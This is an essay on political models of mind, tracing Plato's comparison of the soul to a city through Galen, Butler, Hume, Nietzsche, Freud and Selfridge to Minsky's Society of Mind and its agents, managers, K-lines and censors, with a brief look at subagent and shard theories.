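# The mind as a city: Plato's analogy, Minsky's society of mind, and subagent and shard models

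## Plato's city and soul

A political model of mind explains a mind's behavior by how its parts, each with its own goals, rule, fight or bargain with each other. The most famous early example is in Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Plato compared a person's soul to a city whose classes govern, obey and sometimes fight each other.

Several modern theories also explain one mind by relations among its many parts. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the mind as a society of simple processes, none of which has a mind. Other writers model a person as a committee of subagents, each with its own preferences. According to shard theory, a proposal about people and AI systems that learn from reward, values are many separate influences on decisions, each active in situations like those in which it formed. These theories resemble Plato's,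 but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

### The question and the larger letters

The question of the *Republic* is whether it is always better to be just than unjust. Socrates, Plato's teacher and the main speaker, thinks it is. In Book II Plato has his brother Glaucon set out how hard that is to show. Glaucon says that people want harmless pleasures for their own sake, put up with exercise and medical treatment only for the results, and want health and sight for both reasons. Socrates groups justice with health, but most people would group it with medical treatment. On their view the best thing is to do wrong and get away with it, the worst is to suffer wrong with no means of revenge, and justice is a pact among people too weak to get the best and anxious to avoid the worst.

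Glaucon tells of a shepherd in Lydia who found a ring that made him invisible and used it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. On the view he is presenting, a just man with the same ring would do the same. To leave reputation out of the comparison, Glaucon asks whether a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and who dies under torture for it, is happier than a perfectly unjust man whom everyone honours. His brother Adeimantus adds that Socrates must show what justice and injustice do by themselves to the soul that has them, whether or not gods or men can see.

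Socrates now needs an account of the inside of a person, but he starts with the city. He compares the task to reading small letters from a distance with poor eyesight. Readers who found the same letters written larger elsewhere would read those first, then check whether the small ones matched. Since a city is larger than a person, he suggests, it may contain more justice, and that justice may be easier to make out (368c–369a).

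Whether justice in the city is good evidence about justice in the individual is open to dispute, and Socrates treats the match as something to check. In Book IV he says that if the account of justice fails for the individual, he will go back to the city and try again, rubbing the two together until they strike a light. Elsewhere he sounds more certain. Eric Brown's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Socrates sometimes uses the city as a hint about where to look and sometimes as a premise from which the nature of the just person follows. Brown thinks the argument needs only the hint, because the city can suggest an account of personal justice that nobody would otherwise have considered, and that account can then be judged on its own merits.

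### Three classes and three parts

The city that Socrates builds in speech begins with people who cannot meet all their own needs. A farmer, a builder, a weaver and a cobbler settle together, and each does better work by keeping to the one trade that suits his nature. Glaucon objects that this life is too plain and calls it a city of pigs, so Socrates adds luxuries. The city then needs more land, which leads to war, and it needs professional soldiers because fighting is a trade like any other.

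In Book III Plato divides the soldiers into rulers and auxiliaries. Socrates tests them from childhood with pain, fear and pleasure, and picks as rulers those who never lose the conviction that they must do what is best for the city. The others become auxiliaries, who carry out the rulers' decisions. Farmers, craftsmen and traders make up the third class. Socrates would teach the citizens a founding myth, which he admits is a lie, in which the god who made them mixed gold into the rulers, silver into the auxiliaries, and iron and brass into everyone else. Children don't always inherit their parents' metal, so a brass child of golden parents must move down to the farmers' class, and a farmer's child with gold in him must move up. Rulers and auxiliaries own no land or money, so that they have no reason to prey on the people they guard.

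In Book IV, Plato applies this structure to the soul. Socrates reasons that things which share a name are alike in whatever the name picks out, so a just man must resemble a just city. He adds that a city can get its qualities only from the people in it. If Thracian cities are spirited, for example, that is because Thracians are. The philosopher Bernard Williams later attacked this claim. Socrates then uses cases of inner conflict, such as a thirsty man who refuses to drink, to argue that the soul has three parts: reason, spirit and appetite.

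Socrates gives each part of the soul beliefs, emotions and desires, and the parts differ in what they pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey therefore warns against equating them with thinking, feeling and wanting.

Reason loves truth and wisdom and looks to the good of the whole soul. Spirit loves victory and honour, and it is the source of people's anger at others and at themselves. Socrates likens it to a sheepdog that reason, the shepherd, can call off. Small children are full of spirit long before they can reason. Appetite seeks food, drink, sex and other bodily satisfactions, and because money is the best means of getting these, people ruled by appetite often come to love money above all. Appetite is the largest part and the hardest to satisfy. In Book IX Plato also gives each part its own kind of pleasure and sorts people into lovers of wisdom, of honour and of gain.

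### The four virtues

Socrates assumes that a well-ordered city is wise, courageous, temperate and just. He looks for the first three and takes justice to be whatever is left.

A city is wise because its rulers, who are its smallest class, know how the city as a whole should deal with itself and with other cities. Many citizens know about carpentry or brass pots, but only the rulers have this knowledge. In the same way, a person is wise when reason knows what is good for each part of the soul and for all of them together.

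The city's courage lies in its soldiers, who hold on to what the law has taught them about what to fear, as properly prepared wool holds its purple dye through any washing. A person is courageous when spirit holds on, through pleasure and pain, to what reason has decided about what to fear.

Temperance is agreement between rulers and subjects about who should rule. It belongs to every class rather than to one, and Socrates compares it to a harmony that runs through all the notes of a scale. A person is temperate when spirit and appetite agree with reason that reason should govern.

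Justice, the remaining virtue, is the earlier rule about trades applied to the classes. Each class does its own work and does not meddle in the others'. Socrates sees no great harm in a carpenter and a cobbler swapping tools, but he expects the city's ruin if a trader forces his way in among the soldiers, or a soldier among the rulers. So in a just person, reason rules, spirit supports it, and the two together keep watch over appetite.

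This definition differs greatly from those that other speakers tried in Book I, such as telling the truth and paying one's debts. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, describes the change as a move from what a person does to what a person is like inside. Socrates expects a just soul to lead to just conduct. A man who has one, he says, will not keep gold left with him for safekeeping, rob a temple or betray his friends. Injustice is a revolt of one part of the soul against the whole, and is to the soul what disease is to the body. By now Glaucon thinks the original question has become ridiculous, since nobody would want to live with a ruined soul, whatever else he had.

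### Five cities and five characters

Socrates continues anyway, because he has described only the good case. In Book VIII he argues that there must be as many types of character as there are types of constitution. He says constitutions come from the characters of their citizens, not from "oak or rock", and that those characters determine the direction of everything else. He counts five types of each and describes how each decays into the next.

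Appetite rules all three of the lowest characters, so Plato needs to distinguish kinds of appetite. Necessary appetites are those that people cannot get rid of or that do them good, like the desire for bread. Unnecessary appetites are those that early training could remove, like the desire for elaborate dishes. Some unnecessary appetites are lawless, such as the incestuous desires that come out in dreams.

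| Constitution | Who rules the city | What rules the matching soul | What that soul pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristocracy | The wise, whether one or several | Reason | Wisdom |
| Timocracy, as at Sparta | Soldiers who love honour | Spirit | Honour and victory |
| Oligarchy | The rich, under a property qualification | Necessary appetites | Money |
| Democracy | All citizens, mostly by lot | Unnecessary appetites, each in turn | Whatever it desires at the moment |
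| Tyranny | One master | Lawless appetites | The most intense pleasures |

In Plato's account, one type of character changes into another within families. The timocratic man begins as the son of a good father who keeps out of public life. His father encourages his reason, while his mother and the servants, who complain that the father is unmanly, encourage his spirit and appetite. He compromises by letting spirit rule him. His own son sees him ruined in politics, becomes afraid of poverty, and replaces the love of honour with the love of money. Plato pictures the love of money enthroned in the son's soul like a Persian king, with a gold collar and a sword, while reason and spirit crouch on either side as slaves. Reason may calculate only how to make more money, and spirit may admire only the rich. The scene shows what Plato means by rule, since the defeated parts keep working but serve appetite's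 ends.

Plato's fullest case is democracy, which grows out of oligarchy. In his account, an oligarchy is two hostile cities, one of the rich and one of the poor, and a slight push sets them at war, especially if one side brings in allies from abroad. When the poor win, they kill some of their opponents, drive out others, and share citizenship and office equally among the rest. The resulting city is free and colourful. People live as they please, nobody has to hold office or fight, and men sentenced to death walk about the streets. The city contains every kind of constitution, so anyone who wanted to found a city could choose one there as if at a bazaar.

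Socrates tells the story of the democratic man in the same terms. The son of a thrifty oligarch, he is brought up to suppress any desire that costs money, but then he falls in with people who can supply every sort of pleasure. Appetites from outside strengthen similar appetites already in him, as foreign allies helped a party in the city, while his father and relatives support the thrifty side. Sometimes the thrifty side wins, destroys some of the new desires and exiles others, and order returns. But kindred desires grow in secret and eventually seize the citadel of his soul, which they find empty because he never had the education that would have guarded it. False and boastful arguments then shut the gates against the advice of older friends, as a garrison might refuse envoys. They rename reverence folly and moderation unmanliness, and they bring insolence back from exile under the name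 of good breeding.

If he is lucky, he calms down with age, lets some of the banished elements back in and settles into a constitution of sorts. He now treats all his pleasures as equal, and shakes his head when someone tells him that some are better than others. He lets whichever desire turns up rule him until it is satisfied, as if it had been chosen for office by lot, and then he lets the next one rule. One day he drinks to the sound of the flute, and another day he drinks water and diets. At other times he exercises, idles or dabbles in philosophy, or he jumps up in the assembly and says whatever comes into his head.

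The political terms in this story help explain the young man's character. Foreign allies, exile and the drawing of lots each have a counterpart in him, and the struggle explains how a miser's son ends up with no settled aim. The democratic man's desires take turns ruling him, whereas the tyrannical man, the last in the series, is ruled by a single monstrous passion. In Book IX, Plato describes how people who want to control the tyrannical man plant this passion in him when nothing else has worked, as the protector of his idle and spendthrift appetites.

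Socrates then answers Glaucon that the man in whom reason rules is the happiest and the tyrant is the most wretched. Counting inclusively, he places the tyrant third from the oligarch and the oligarch third from the philosopher-king. He multiplies three by three and cubes the result to conclude that the king's life is 729 times as pleasant as the tyrant's. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, advised readers not to take the calculation too seriously.

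Socrates asks anyone who still thinks that injustice benefits the unjust to imagine three creatures grown together into one (588b–589b). The largest by far is a beast with a ring of tame and wild heads, which it can grow and change at will. The second is a lion, and the third and smallest is a man. The outer shape of a man surrounds all three, so anyone who cannot see inside takes the whole for one human being. Plato explains that praising injustice means saying it is good for a person to feast the beast and the lion and starve the man inside, until they drag him wherever they like. The friend of justice wants the man inside to rule. On this view, the inner man should tend the beast as a farmer tends a field, encouraging the tame heads and stopping the growth of the wild ones, and he should make the lion his ally.

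### What makes a model of mind political

Three claims make a model of mind political, and Plato holds all of them.

One claim is that the mind has several parts, each a distinct source of desire, judgement or action. A mind can have several desires without having several parts. McAleer gives the example of somebody who is very hungry and very tired but cannot eat and sleep at once. The person will probably act on the stronger desire, and explaining this doesn't require more than one source of desire.

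The parts must also have ends of their own. Plato's spirit pursues honour and has to be forced or trained to serve money, whereas a clock's spring pursues nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, on the most direct reading each part is like an independent agent, meaning something usefully described as pursuing ends. Some scholars think the parts are only conceptual divisions of a single soul, which would make Plato's model much less political than it looks.

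Finally, what the person does must depend on how the parts relate to one another. Plato describes one part ruling the others in the oligarchic man, an alliance between reason and spirit in the just man, and something close to bargaining in the timocratic youth, who compromises between his father's influence and everyone else's. All of these people have the same three parts, so to predict how they live, one would have to know not only the parts and their desires but also which part is in charge and which others support it. The city is a model of one mind and does not imply that there are literal citizens in the head. Real groups, whether of people or of AI systems working together, are a different subject, even where the same words apply.

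Some of the modern models concern AI systems, most of which are now neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value called its activation. A training program starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct output and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, needs no correct output, because it scores what the system does and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model is a large neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by making this prediction repeatedly. Developers usually train it further, partly by reward, to make it useful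 as an assistant. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

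## From Plato to the twentieth century

Many later writers have compared the mind to a state, a society or a crowd. Some of them name Plato, argue with him, or say where they got the idea. For others there is only a likeness, which doesn't show that Plato influenced them, because anyone who has wanted two things at once and lived under a government could think of the comparison without reading the *Republic*. The likeness also varies. Some writers divide the mind into parts, as Plato does, but don't give each part its own desires, while others include the desires but leave out the rightful ruler.

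### Chrysippus and Galen

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens about fifty years after Plato's death, rejected his divided soul. Chrysippus, who led the school in the later third century BC, counted eight parts of the soul: the five senses, speech, the power of reproduction, and a commanding part that he placed in the heart. But he held that only the commanding part judges or wants anything, and that in an adult it is entirely rational. Grief, for example, is a judgement that something bad has happened and that it is right to be downcast about it. A man who can't control his anger therefore hasn't been overpowered by a second part of himself. Chrysippus compared him to a runner, who moves his own legs but, unlike a walker, cannot stop at once.

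Plato's main evidence that the mind has parts was the experience of being torn. Plutarch, a Platonist writing around AD 100, reports a Stoic reply that a single reason turns first one way and then the other, so quickly that people mistake the alternation for two things fighting at once. Chrysippus's model therefore drops all three claims that make Plato's political. It has only one source of desire and judgement, so there are no separate parts to rule or bargain with each other.

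Galen, a Greek physician of the second century AD, attacked Chrysippus at length in *On the Doctrines of Hippocrates and Plato*. He defended Plato's three parts and gave each an organ: reason the brain, spirit the heart, and appetite the liver. Chrysippus had argued that reason was in the heart, partly by quoting poets and partly by observing that people point to their chests when they say "I". Galen preferred to use dissection, including of living animals. When he tied or cut certain nerves in an animal's neck, it lost its voice but kept struggling. Pressing on the exposed brain took away sensation and movement, while pressing on the exposed heart did not.

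These experiments were good evidence against a commanding part in the heart but much weaker evidence for Plato's divided soul, since a Stoic could place the single commanding part in the brain and leave the rest of his theory unchanged. Galen also admitted that he had no equally direct demonstration that appetite is in the liver.

Galen's other arguments against Chrysippus were psychological. In Euripides' play, Medea says that she knows the evil she is about to do, but that her anger is stronger than her deliberations. Chrysippus was fond of the play, but Galen thought these lines refuted him because they describe reason losing to something else. Galen also cited Posidonius, a later Stoic who had asked why grief fades while the judgement behind it stays the same. A widower may think his loss just as bad after ten years and yet no longer weep, which would need explaining if grief were only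 the judgement.

Galen acknowledges his debt to Plato in the title of his book. We know of the dispute mainly through him. Most of what survives of Chrysippus's work on the passions is what Galen quoted to refute it, so he is not a neutral witness to how well the Stoics could reply.

### Butler's constitution and Hume's republic

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued in sermons published in 1726 that virtue consists in following human nature. He described that nature as a "constitution" in which appetites, passions, self-love and conscience stand in a certain order, rather than as a list of parts. He compared it to a watch, since someone who had seen every wheel but did not know how they fit together would not know what a watch was. This was his answer to the objection that people follow their nature whatever they do, because greed and anger are natural too.

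Butler puts conscience at the top of that order, and his main point is that it keeps its authority even when a stronger appetite prevails. An animal that takes the bait in a trap follows its strongest appetite and acts according to its nature. A man who sees that the same choice will ruin him, and makes it anyway, acts against his nature, even though his appetite was stronger. In the same way, rebels who overpower a lawful government break the constitution and do not become the lawful government. Butler writes that if conscience had power "as it has manifest authority", it would govern the world.

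Like Plato, Butler divides the mind into several parts with different objects, and he holds that a person's condition depends on how those parts relate to each other. He also keeps a natural ruler, which he calls conscience. He is the closest of the modern writers to Plato in form, but the debt he acknowledges is to "the ancient moralists" who said that virtue is following nature. He was openly explaining that formula, which was above all a slogan of the Stoics, who had rejected Plato's divided soul.

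In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume used a political comparison to explain what makes someone the same person over time. When he looks inside himself, he finds particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, love or pain, but never a self that has them. He concludes that a mind is a bundle of perceptions linked by resemblance and causation. He compares the soul to "a republic or commonwealth", whose members are tied to each other by government and subordination and bring new members into being. A republic can replace all its citizens, and even its laws, and remain the same republic. Likewise, a person can change in character, as well as in thoughts and sensations, and remain the same person.

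Hume's comparison of the mind to a republic is a political image but not a political model of mind. The republic's many members are united by their relations to one another, but they are perceptions, and a sensation of cold, for example, has no aim and cannot form an alliance. Hume also uses the comparison to explain how a person persists over time, whereas Plato used his to explain how a person behaves.

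Hume's republic also has no natural ruler. Later in the *Treatise* he denies that reason and passion fight, because reason alone never moves anyone to act. He writes that reason is, and ought to be, the "slave of the passions". Reason is also a slave in Plato's oligarchic man, but there it is the rightful ruler, and the desire for money has suppressed its love of truth. Hume thinks reason has no ends of its own.

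Hume knew Butler's work, since he names him in the introduction to the *Treatise* among the philosophers who had begun to put the study of human nature on a new footing. But this doesn't show that he took his republic analogy from Butler's constitution analogy, and he credits nobody in the passage itself.

### Nietzsche's drives and Freud's three masters

Friedrich Nietzsche again described the parts of the mind as having goals of their own. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he attacks the belief that the soul is a single indivisible thing and suggests that science should consider it a social structure of drives and emotions. Every drive, he says, would like to be master. When someone wills an action, some parts command and others obey, but the person overlooks this division by calling the whole "I". He feels free because he identifies with the part in command, much as a ruling class regards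 the state's successes as its own.

Nietzsche's account of self-control shows most clearly how he departs from Plato. In *Daybreak* (1881) he lists six ways to fight a violent drive, including avoiding occasions for it, restricting it to fixed times, and indulging it until it disgusts. He argues that when people think they are complaining about a drive, one drive is complaining about another, and the intellect is only the rival drive's tool. Plato would have said that reason was restraining appetite for the good of the whole soul. Nietzsche's drives have ends, and they rule and revolt, but none of them is responsible for the whole.

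Nietzsche certainly knew Plato's analogy. He was a professor of classics who lectured on Plato's dialogues, and in the preface to *Beyond Good and Evil* he calls Plato's pure mind and "good in itself" the most dangerous of errors. But he doesn't present the society of drives as a revision of the *Republic* when he proposes it, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that he was drawing on Plato there.

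Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, divided the mind into three in *The Ego and the Id* (1923). The id is the source of instinctual wishes and presses for their satisfaction. The ego deals with the outside world and tries to keep the person safe. The superego, which forms as a child takes in its parents' authority, judges the ego and punishes it with guilt. Freud compares the ego to a rider who often has to guide a stronger horse where it already wants to go. He also compares it to a constitutional monarch, whose assent every law needs but who hesitates to veto anything parliament has passed. In a later lecture, he describes the ego as serving three harsh masters: the outside world, the superego and the id.

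Freud keeps all three of Plato's political claims, since his parts of the mind are distinct, want different things, and determine conduct through their struggles and compromises. But his ruler is weak. Plato's reason knows what is good for each part, while Freud's ego mostly tries to avoid trouble, and the moral authority above it can be cruel and partly unconscious.

There is no record that Freud took his division of the mind into id, ego and superego from Plato's three parts of the soul, though the two are easy to match and readers often conclude that he did. He did know at least one passage of the *Republic*, because *The Interpretation of Dreams* cites Plato's remark, from the discussion of lawless appetites, that good men only dream what wicked men do. He credited the word "id" (in German simply "the it") to the physician Georg Groddeck and added that Groddeck was no doubt following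 Nietzsche, although Freud had earlier said that he denied himself the pleasure of reading Nietzsche to keep his own observations free of him.

### Selfridge's demons

The next stage came from engineering. In a 1959 paper, Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, described a pattern-recognising program called Pandemonium. Its components, which he called demons, work in layers. The lowest demons hold the incoming data. Above them, computational demons each measure some feature of it. Cognitive demons, one for each possible answer, take a weighted sum of these measurements, as a unit in a neural network does with its inputs. If a demon gives two features weights of 3 and 4, and the features measure 2 and 1, its total is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Selfridge called this total a shriek. At the top, a decision demon picks the answer with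 the loudest shriek.

One of his test problems was Morse code sent by hand, in which the lengths of dots and dashes vary between operators. The program improves by adjusting its weights in small steps and keeping the changes that help. It can also discard computational demons that contribute little, and make new ones by altering or combining those that contribute more.

Pandemonium is less political than its shrieking demons suggest. It has many parts, and the result depends on how their outputs compare, but the demon for a dash has no preference about whether the answer is a dash. It cannot silence a rival, recruit an ally or give way in return for something, and its total would be the same if the other cognitive demons were removed. The decision demon doesn't rule the others, since it only finds the largest number. Selfridge showed that simple processes could compete without any of them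 understanding the task. He did this by leaving out the parts' own goals, which Plato, Nietzsche and Freud had all kept.

### What Minsky took, and from whom

The evidence suggests that Minsky's society of mind did not come from Plato, although its name suggests a debt to him more than that of any other modern theory. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky names as forerunners Freud, the child psychologist Jean Piaget, the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had studied how networks of nerve cells might compute. The book's index has many entries for Freud, two for Hume, and none for Plato or Nietzsche. A bibliography that accompanied drafts of his later book, *The Emotion Machine*, includes Aristotle, Augustine, Descartes and Kant, but not Plato. It lists two works by Hume, but not the *Treatise*, where the republic analogy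 appears.

There is no evidence that Minsky used Plato's comparison, though an index can't prove that he never read it, and he could have picked it up second hand.

Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, quotes a paper from the 1970s in which Minsky said that Freud and Piaget "play important roles" in the theory he was developing with Seymour Papert. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky traces his "censors", agents that suppress other agents, to Freud and cites Freud's book on jokes. Freud's censor was already a political image, since he had compared the disguises in dreams to those of a writer who has to get unwelcome truths past the authorities. So at least one political term passed from a theory of the divided mind into Minsky's, though it came from newspaper censorship rather than Plato's city.

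Minsky went further in later remarks. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase* (1998), he calls Freud a pioneer of advanced computer science for being willing to suppose that a mind has many compartments. In an interview recorded in 2011, Web of Stories' *Warren McCulloch*, he says that Freud "had the first society of mind". Both remarks are retrospective, and people tend to find precursors once they have a theory. The 1970s paper is better evidence because he wrote it while the theory was taking shape.

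A robot may have influenced Minsky's idea of a society of mind even more than Freud did. In the late 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students built a machine with a camera and a mechanical hand that copied structures made of children's blocks. No single method of seeing worked well, and they ended up writing hundreds of small programs. In a passage that Singh quotes, Minsky says that this experience led to many of his ideas about societies of mind, "more than anything we'd learned about psychology".

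Selfridge's Pandemonium probably influenced Minsky, but the link is hard to establish. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition* (1983), Minsky recalls being fascinated by Selfridge's ideas and joining his group at Lincoln Laboratory in 1956. The two wrote a paper together on learning in random networks, and Minsky spoke at the 1958 symposium where Selfridge presented Pandemonium, so he very likely knew its demons well. But the debt he describes in the 1983 recollection is for his ideals of how to build a laboratory, and he doesn't say there that Pandemonium influenced him. The glossary entry for "demon" in *The Society of Mind* partly credits Eugene Charniak's 1972 thesis on how children understand stories, and doesn't mention Selfridge.

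Minsky was also ambivalent about comparing the mind to a society. His early papers, as Singh quotes them, refer to "quasi-political hierarchies" and to a mental society that works much like a human administrative organisation. By 1986 he was more guarded, explaining in the *Glossary and Bibliography* that he kept the word "community" for groups of people because he did not want to suggest that a mind resembles one "in any particular way". Elsewhere, in remarks collected by organism.earth, he compares what is in a person's head to "a whole city", and the mind to a big corporation with nobody in charge. Although the city remark may recall the *Republic*, Plato's city was supposed to have somebody in charge.

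There is not yet good evidence that subagent models or shard theory descend from Plato or Minsky. Subagent models draw on economists' theory of preference, and shard theory draws on how reward changes a learning system, so someone could arrive at either without having read the *Republic* or *The Society of Mind*. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a study of language models, cites Minsky but belongs to neither group. The resemblance of subagent models and shard theory to Plato's analogy is a reason to test his critics' objections on them, but it isn't enough to show that he influenced them.

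## Minsky's society of mind

Minsky wrote *The Society of Mind* as a collection of essays, most of them a page long. In the prologue, he proposes building a mind out of mindless parts, which went against a common view in AI research. Singh quotes Allen Newell, another founder of the field, who wrote in 1962 that a problem-solving program should be "a single personality" wandering over its goals like an explorer over the countryside.

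### Intelligence without an intelligent part

Minsky's best argument is that an explanation of an ability must end in processes that don't have that ability. Suppose a psychologist says that a child recognises a toy block because something inside the child looks at the image and recognises it. That inner something has the ability the psychologist set out to explain, so it needs explaining too. In *The World of Blocks*, Minsky compares theories that leave such a part unexplained to a nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a small man hidden inside. His rule is to check every part and, if a part has to do something complicated, to replace it with a group of parts that do simpler things.

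Minsky uses the example of a mouse in a box to answer the objection that a whole can't be intelligent if none of its parts are. No single board can hold a mouse, since the mouse just walks around it, but six boards nailed together can, because each blocks a different direction. The example shows that a whole can do what none of its parts can, but to show that intelligence works this way, Minsky needs actual cases in which simple processes add up to a skill.

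Minsky was not always so strict about excluding inner persons from his account of the mind. In an unpublished 1976 draft quoted by Singh, he and Papert denied that any single agent has significant intelligence, but they also called the agents "sub-persons" and claimed that the conversations people have with themselves really happen. By 1986 Minsky had dropped the inner persons, although the agents' names still made them sound like construction workers.

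### Builder

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower of blocks. The top process, Builder, switches on three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End checks whether it is high enough. Adding a block is still too complicated for one simple process, so Add switches on Find, Get and Put. Get uses Move to bring the hand to the block and Grasp to close the fingers, while Put uses Move again and then Release. When Minsky writes that Builder "asks for help", he means only that it switches on other processes.

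Minsky calls any part or process of the mind an agent if it is simple enough to understand by itself. The term doesn't imply that the part pursues ends. An agency is a group of parts considered by what it does as a unit. Builder can be called either. Someone who saw only its results would conclude that it knows how to make towers, but someone who looked inside would find a few switches and no knowledge of towers. Minsky compares this to a steering wheel, which a driver treats as a thing that turns the car and a mechanic treats as one part that turns a shaft, which turns a gear, which pulls a rod.

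The skill of building a tower depends on how the parts connect. No one could predict from a list of Find, Get, Put and Move that together they could build one, because the list omits which process switches on which. Minsky makes the same point about human communities, where understanding the group requires knowing who talks to whom as well as what each person can do.

Building a tower also takes much more than the diagram suggests. Some process has to recognise blocks in different lights and when they are partly hidden. Another has to guide the arm without hitting the tower or the child's face. Find must not pick the block that is holding up the top of the tower, so it needs some way to take account of what the child is trying to do. Adults call this common sense, and Minsky thinks it looks simple to them only because they learned it too early to remember learning it.

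Builder meets one of the three conditions for a political model, since the result depends on relations among many parts. It is less clear whether its parts have ends. Minsky explains how they could with the difference-engine, an idea he took from Newell and Herbert Simon's work on problem solving. A difference-engine holds a description of some situation as its goal, compares it with the present situation, and acts to reduce the differences. According to the *Glossary and Bibliography*, a person's many agencies may therefore have different goals without the person being aware of them. Having an end in this sense requires much less than Plato attributes to spirit, which feels shame and loves honour. But difference-engines can still conflict, because two with incompatible goals can interfere with each other.

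### The child at play

Most children also like to knock towers down, so in *Conflict* Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. If there is nothing to smash, Wrecker can put Builder to work. The two agents conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not yet for Builder.

Builder and Wrecker both work under Play-with-Blocks, which has two rivals, Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three come under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky assumes that a conflict spreads upward if it goes on too long, and he gives the child no inner judge to choose between Builder and Wrecker.

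As an invented example, suppose that Play-with-Blocks has a strength of 10 and Play-with-Dolls a strength of 7, and that Play-with-Blocks loses one point for each minute Builder and Wrecker are deadlocked. If the deadlock ends within two minutes, the child carries on with the blocks. By the fourth minute, Play-with-Blocks is down to 6 and can't suppress Play-with-Dolls. If the deadlock continues, Play itself weakens, and a child who was already slightly hungry goes to look for food. Play also loses control of Wrecker, so the child may give the tower one last kick. Minsky suggests that the kick isn't senseless, because it may show other people that the child is frustrated.

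Minsky calls this the principle of noncompromise. In the book's wording, which Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* copies, an agent keeps losing status among its competitors while its subordinates are in conflict, until other agents take control. In his own glossary, Minsky instead says it may be better to ignore both sides of a conflict and give control to a third, independent agency. The first version describes how an agent loses control, so hunger can end the argument about the tower even though it has no bearing on how high the tower should be. The second is a strategy for solving the problem, and it works only if the third agency has something useful to contribute.

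The upward version prevents endless deadlock without needing any part that understands both sides, but the outcome can have little to do with what is good for the child. The child eats because two small processes conflict over a tower, whereas in Plato's just soul, reason would stop the game because it was time to eat.

The mechanism also has a gap, because noncompromise needs managers that weaken gradually, but Minsky writes in his glossary that the book treats every agent as either fully on or fully off. A programmer could define Play's strength as the number of its smaller agents that are on, or could store the strength somewhere else, and the two programs might behave differently.

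### Water jars and managers

Minsky uses the second version of his principle of noncompromise to explain an experiment by Piaget. An experimenter pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one while a child watches. Younger children usually think there is now more water, but older children know the amount is the same.

In Minsky's *Papert's Principle*, three simple agents compare the amounts of water. Tall answers "more" because the water reaches higher, Thin answers "less" because the column is narrower, and Confined answers "same" because nobody added or spilled any water. If the agents have a fixed order of priority with Tall first, the child answers "more". The older child has the same three agents and two new managers, Appearance and History. Appearance manages Tall and Thin. It passes on an answer when only one of them is active, and passes on nothing when they disagree. History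 then uses Confined's answer, so the child correctly answers "same".

The child's answer depends on which agents are grouped. Suppose a manager were in charge of Tall and Confined instead. Their answers, "more" and "same", would conflict, so the manager would pass on nothing. That would leave Thin to decide, and the child would say that the tall jar held less water. The child would have the same three pieces of knowledge and the same rule about conflict, but would be wrong in the opposite direction.

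Papert proposed this explanation in the 1960s, and Minsky called the general idea Papert's principle. It is that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from finding new administrative ways to use what one already knows. According to most earlier theories, children develop new kinds of reasoning as they get older. Minsky agreed, but he thought those theories neglected how the mind organises what it already has.

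In *Education and Development*, Minsky describes a researcher named Gilbert who gave the conservation test to a girl called Julie. She said that one jar looked as if it held more, but that he should ask her brother Henry, because "He has conservation already". Minsky uses the story to suggest that a child can have many of the ingredients of the right answer before she can organise them. The story is very weak evidence for this, because Julie may simply have heard Henry praised for passing the same test.

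Minsky's account fits Piaget's result, but it also leaves the hardest step unexplained. Minsky says the mind should group Tall with Thin because they resemble each other more than either resembles Confined. But he doesn't say how a child's mind would measure the resemblance, or know that this resemblance was the one that mattered.

Engineers' experience with blackboard systems gives some independent support to the idea of managers. In a blackboard system, several specialised programs read from and write to a shared store of information. Singh reports that it was hard to control what the programs did with this information, and that nobody had built a system with hundreds of them. He thinks these systems may need more knowledge about when to use each kind of knowledge, and Minsky gave managers the job of deciding this.

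In the same essay, an imaginary parent asks Minsky why his agents always attack each other instead of cooperating. He replies that the early chapters give this impression because he had to begin with relatively simple cases.

### K-lines, censors and B-brains

Minsky proposed that when a person solves a problem, the mind makes a K-line so that it can use the solution again. A K-line is a wire-like structure that attaches to whichever agents are active at the time. Activating it later turns those agents back on and puts the person into roughly the state of mind that worked before. The K-line may bring back false starts and surprises along with the answer, so the person remembers something of how the solution came about.

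A simple version of a K-line would be like painting red every tool used to repair a bicycle, then reaching for the red tools next time. After enough different repairs, nearly every tool would be red. Minsky solves this by varying the strength of the connections. A K-line attaches strongly to agents at one middle level of detail, and weakly to those above and below it. The weak connections supply assumptions that the new situation can easily replace. Someone who remembers how to fix a puncture will then expect a wheel of the usual size, but can drop that expectation if the wheel is smaller.

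People also need to learn what not to do. A suppressor blocks an action after the bad idea has occurred. A censor works earlier: it recognises states of mind that usually lead to the bad idea and prevents the idea from occurring. If a child is about to pull out the block that supports a tower, a suppressor stops the child from pulling it, while a censor would have kept the child from thinking of that block. Suppressors are easier to build and use less memory because they need to recognise only the idea itself, but the time spent having the idea is wasted.

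Minsky thought that people who laugh at a joke may be learning about a mistake in reasoning. He also suspected that censors and similar agents make up the larger part of human memory. He thought psychologists had neglected censors because it is hard to study what people do not think. That difficulty is also the main problem with his claim about memory, since a censor that works perfectly leaves no thought for anyone to report.

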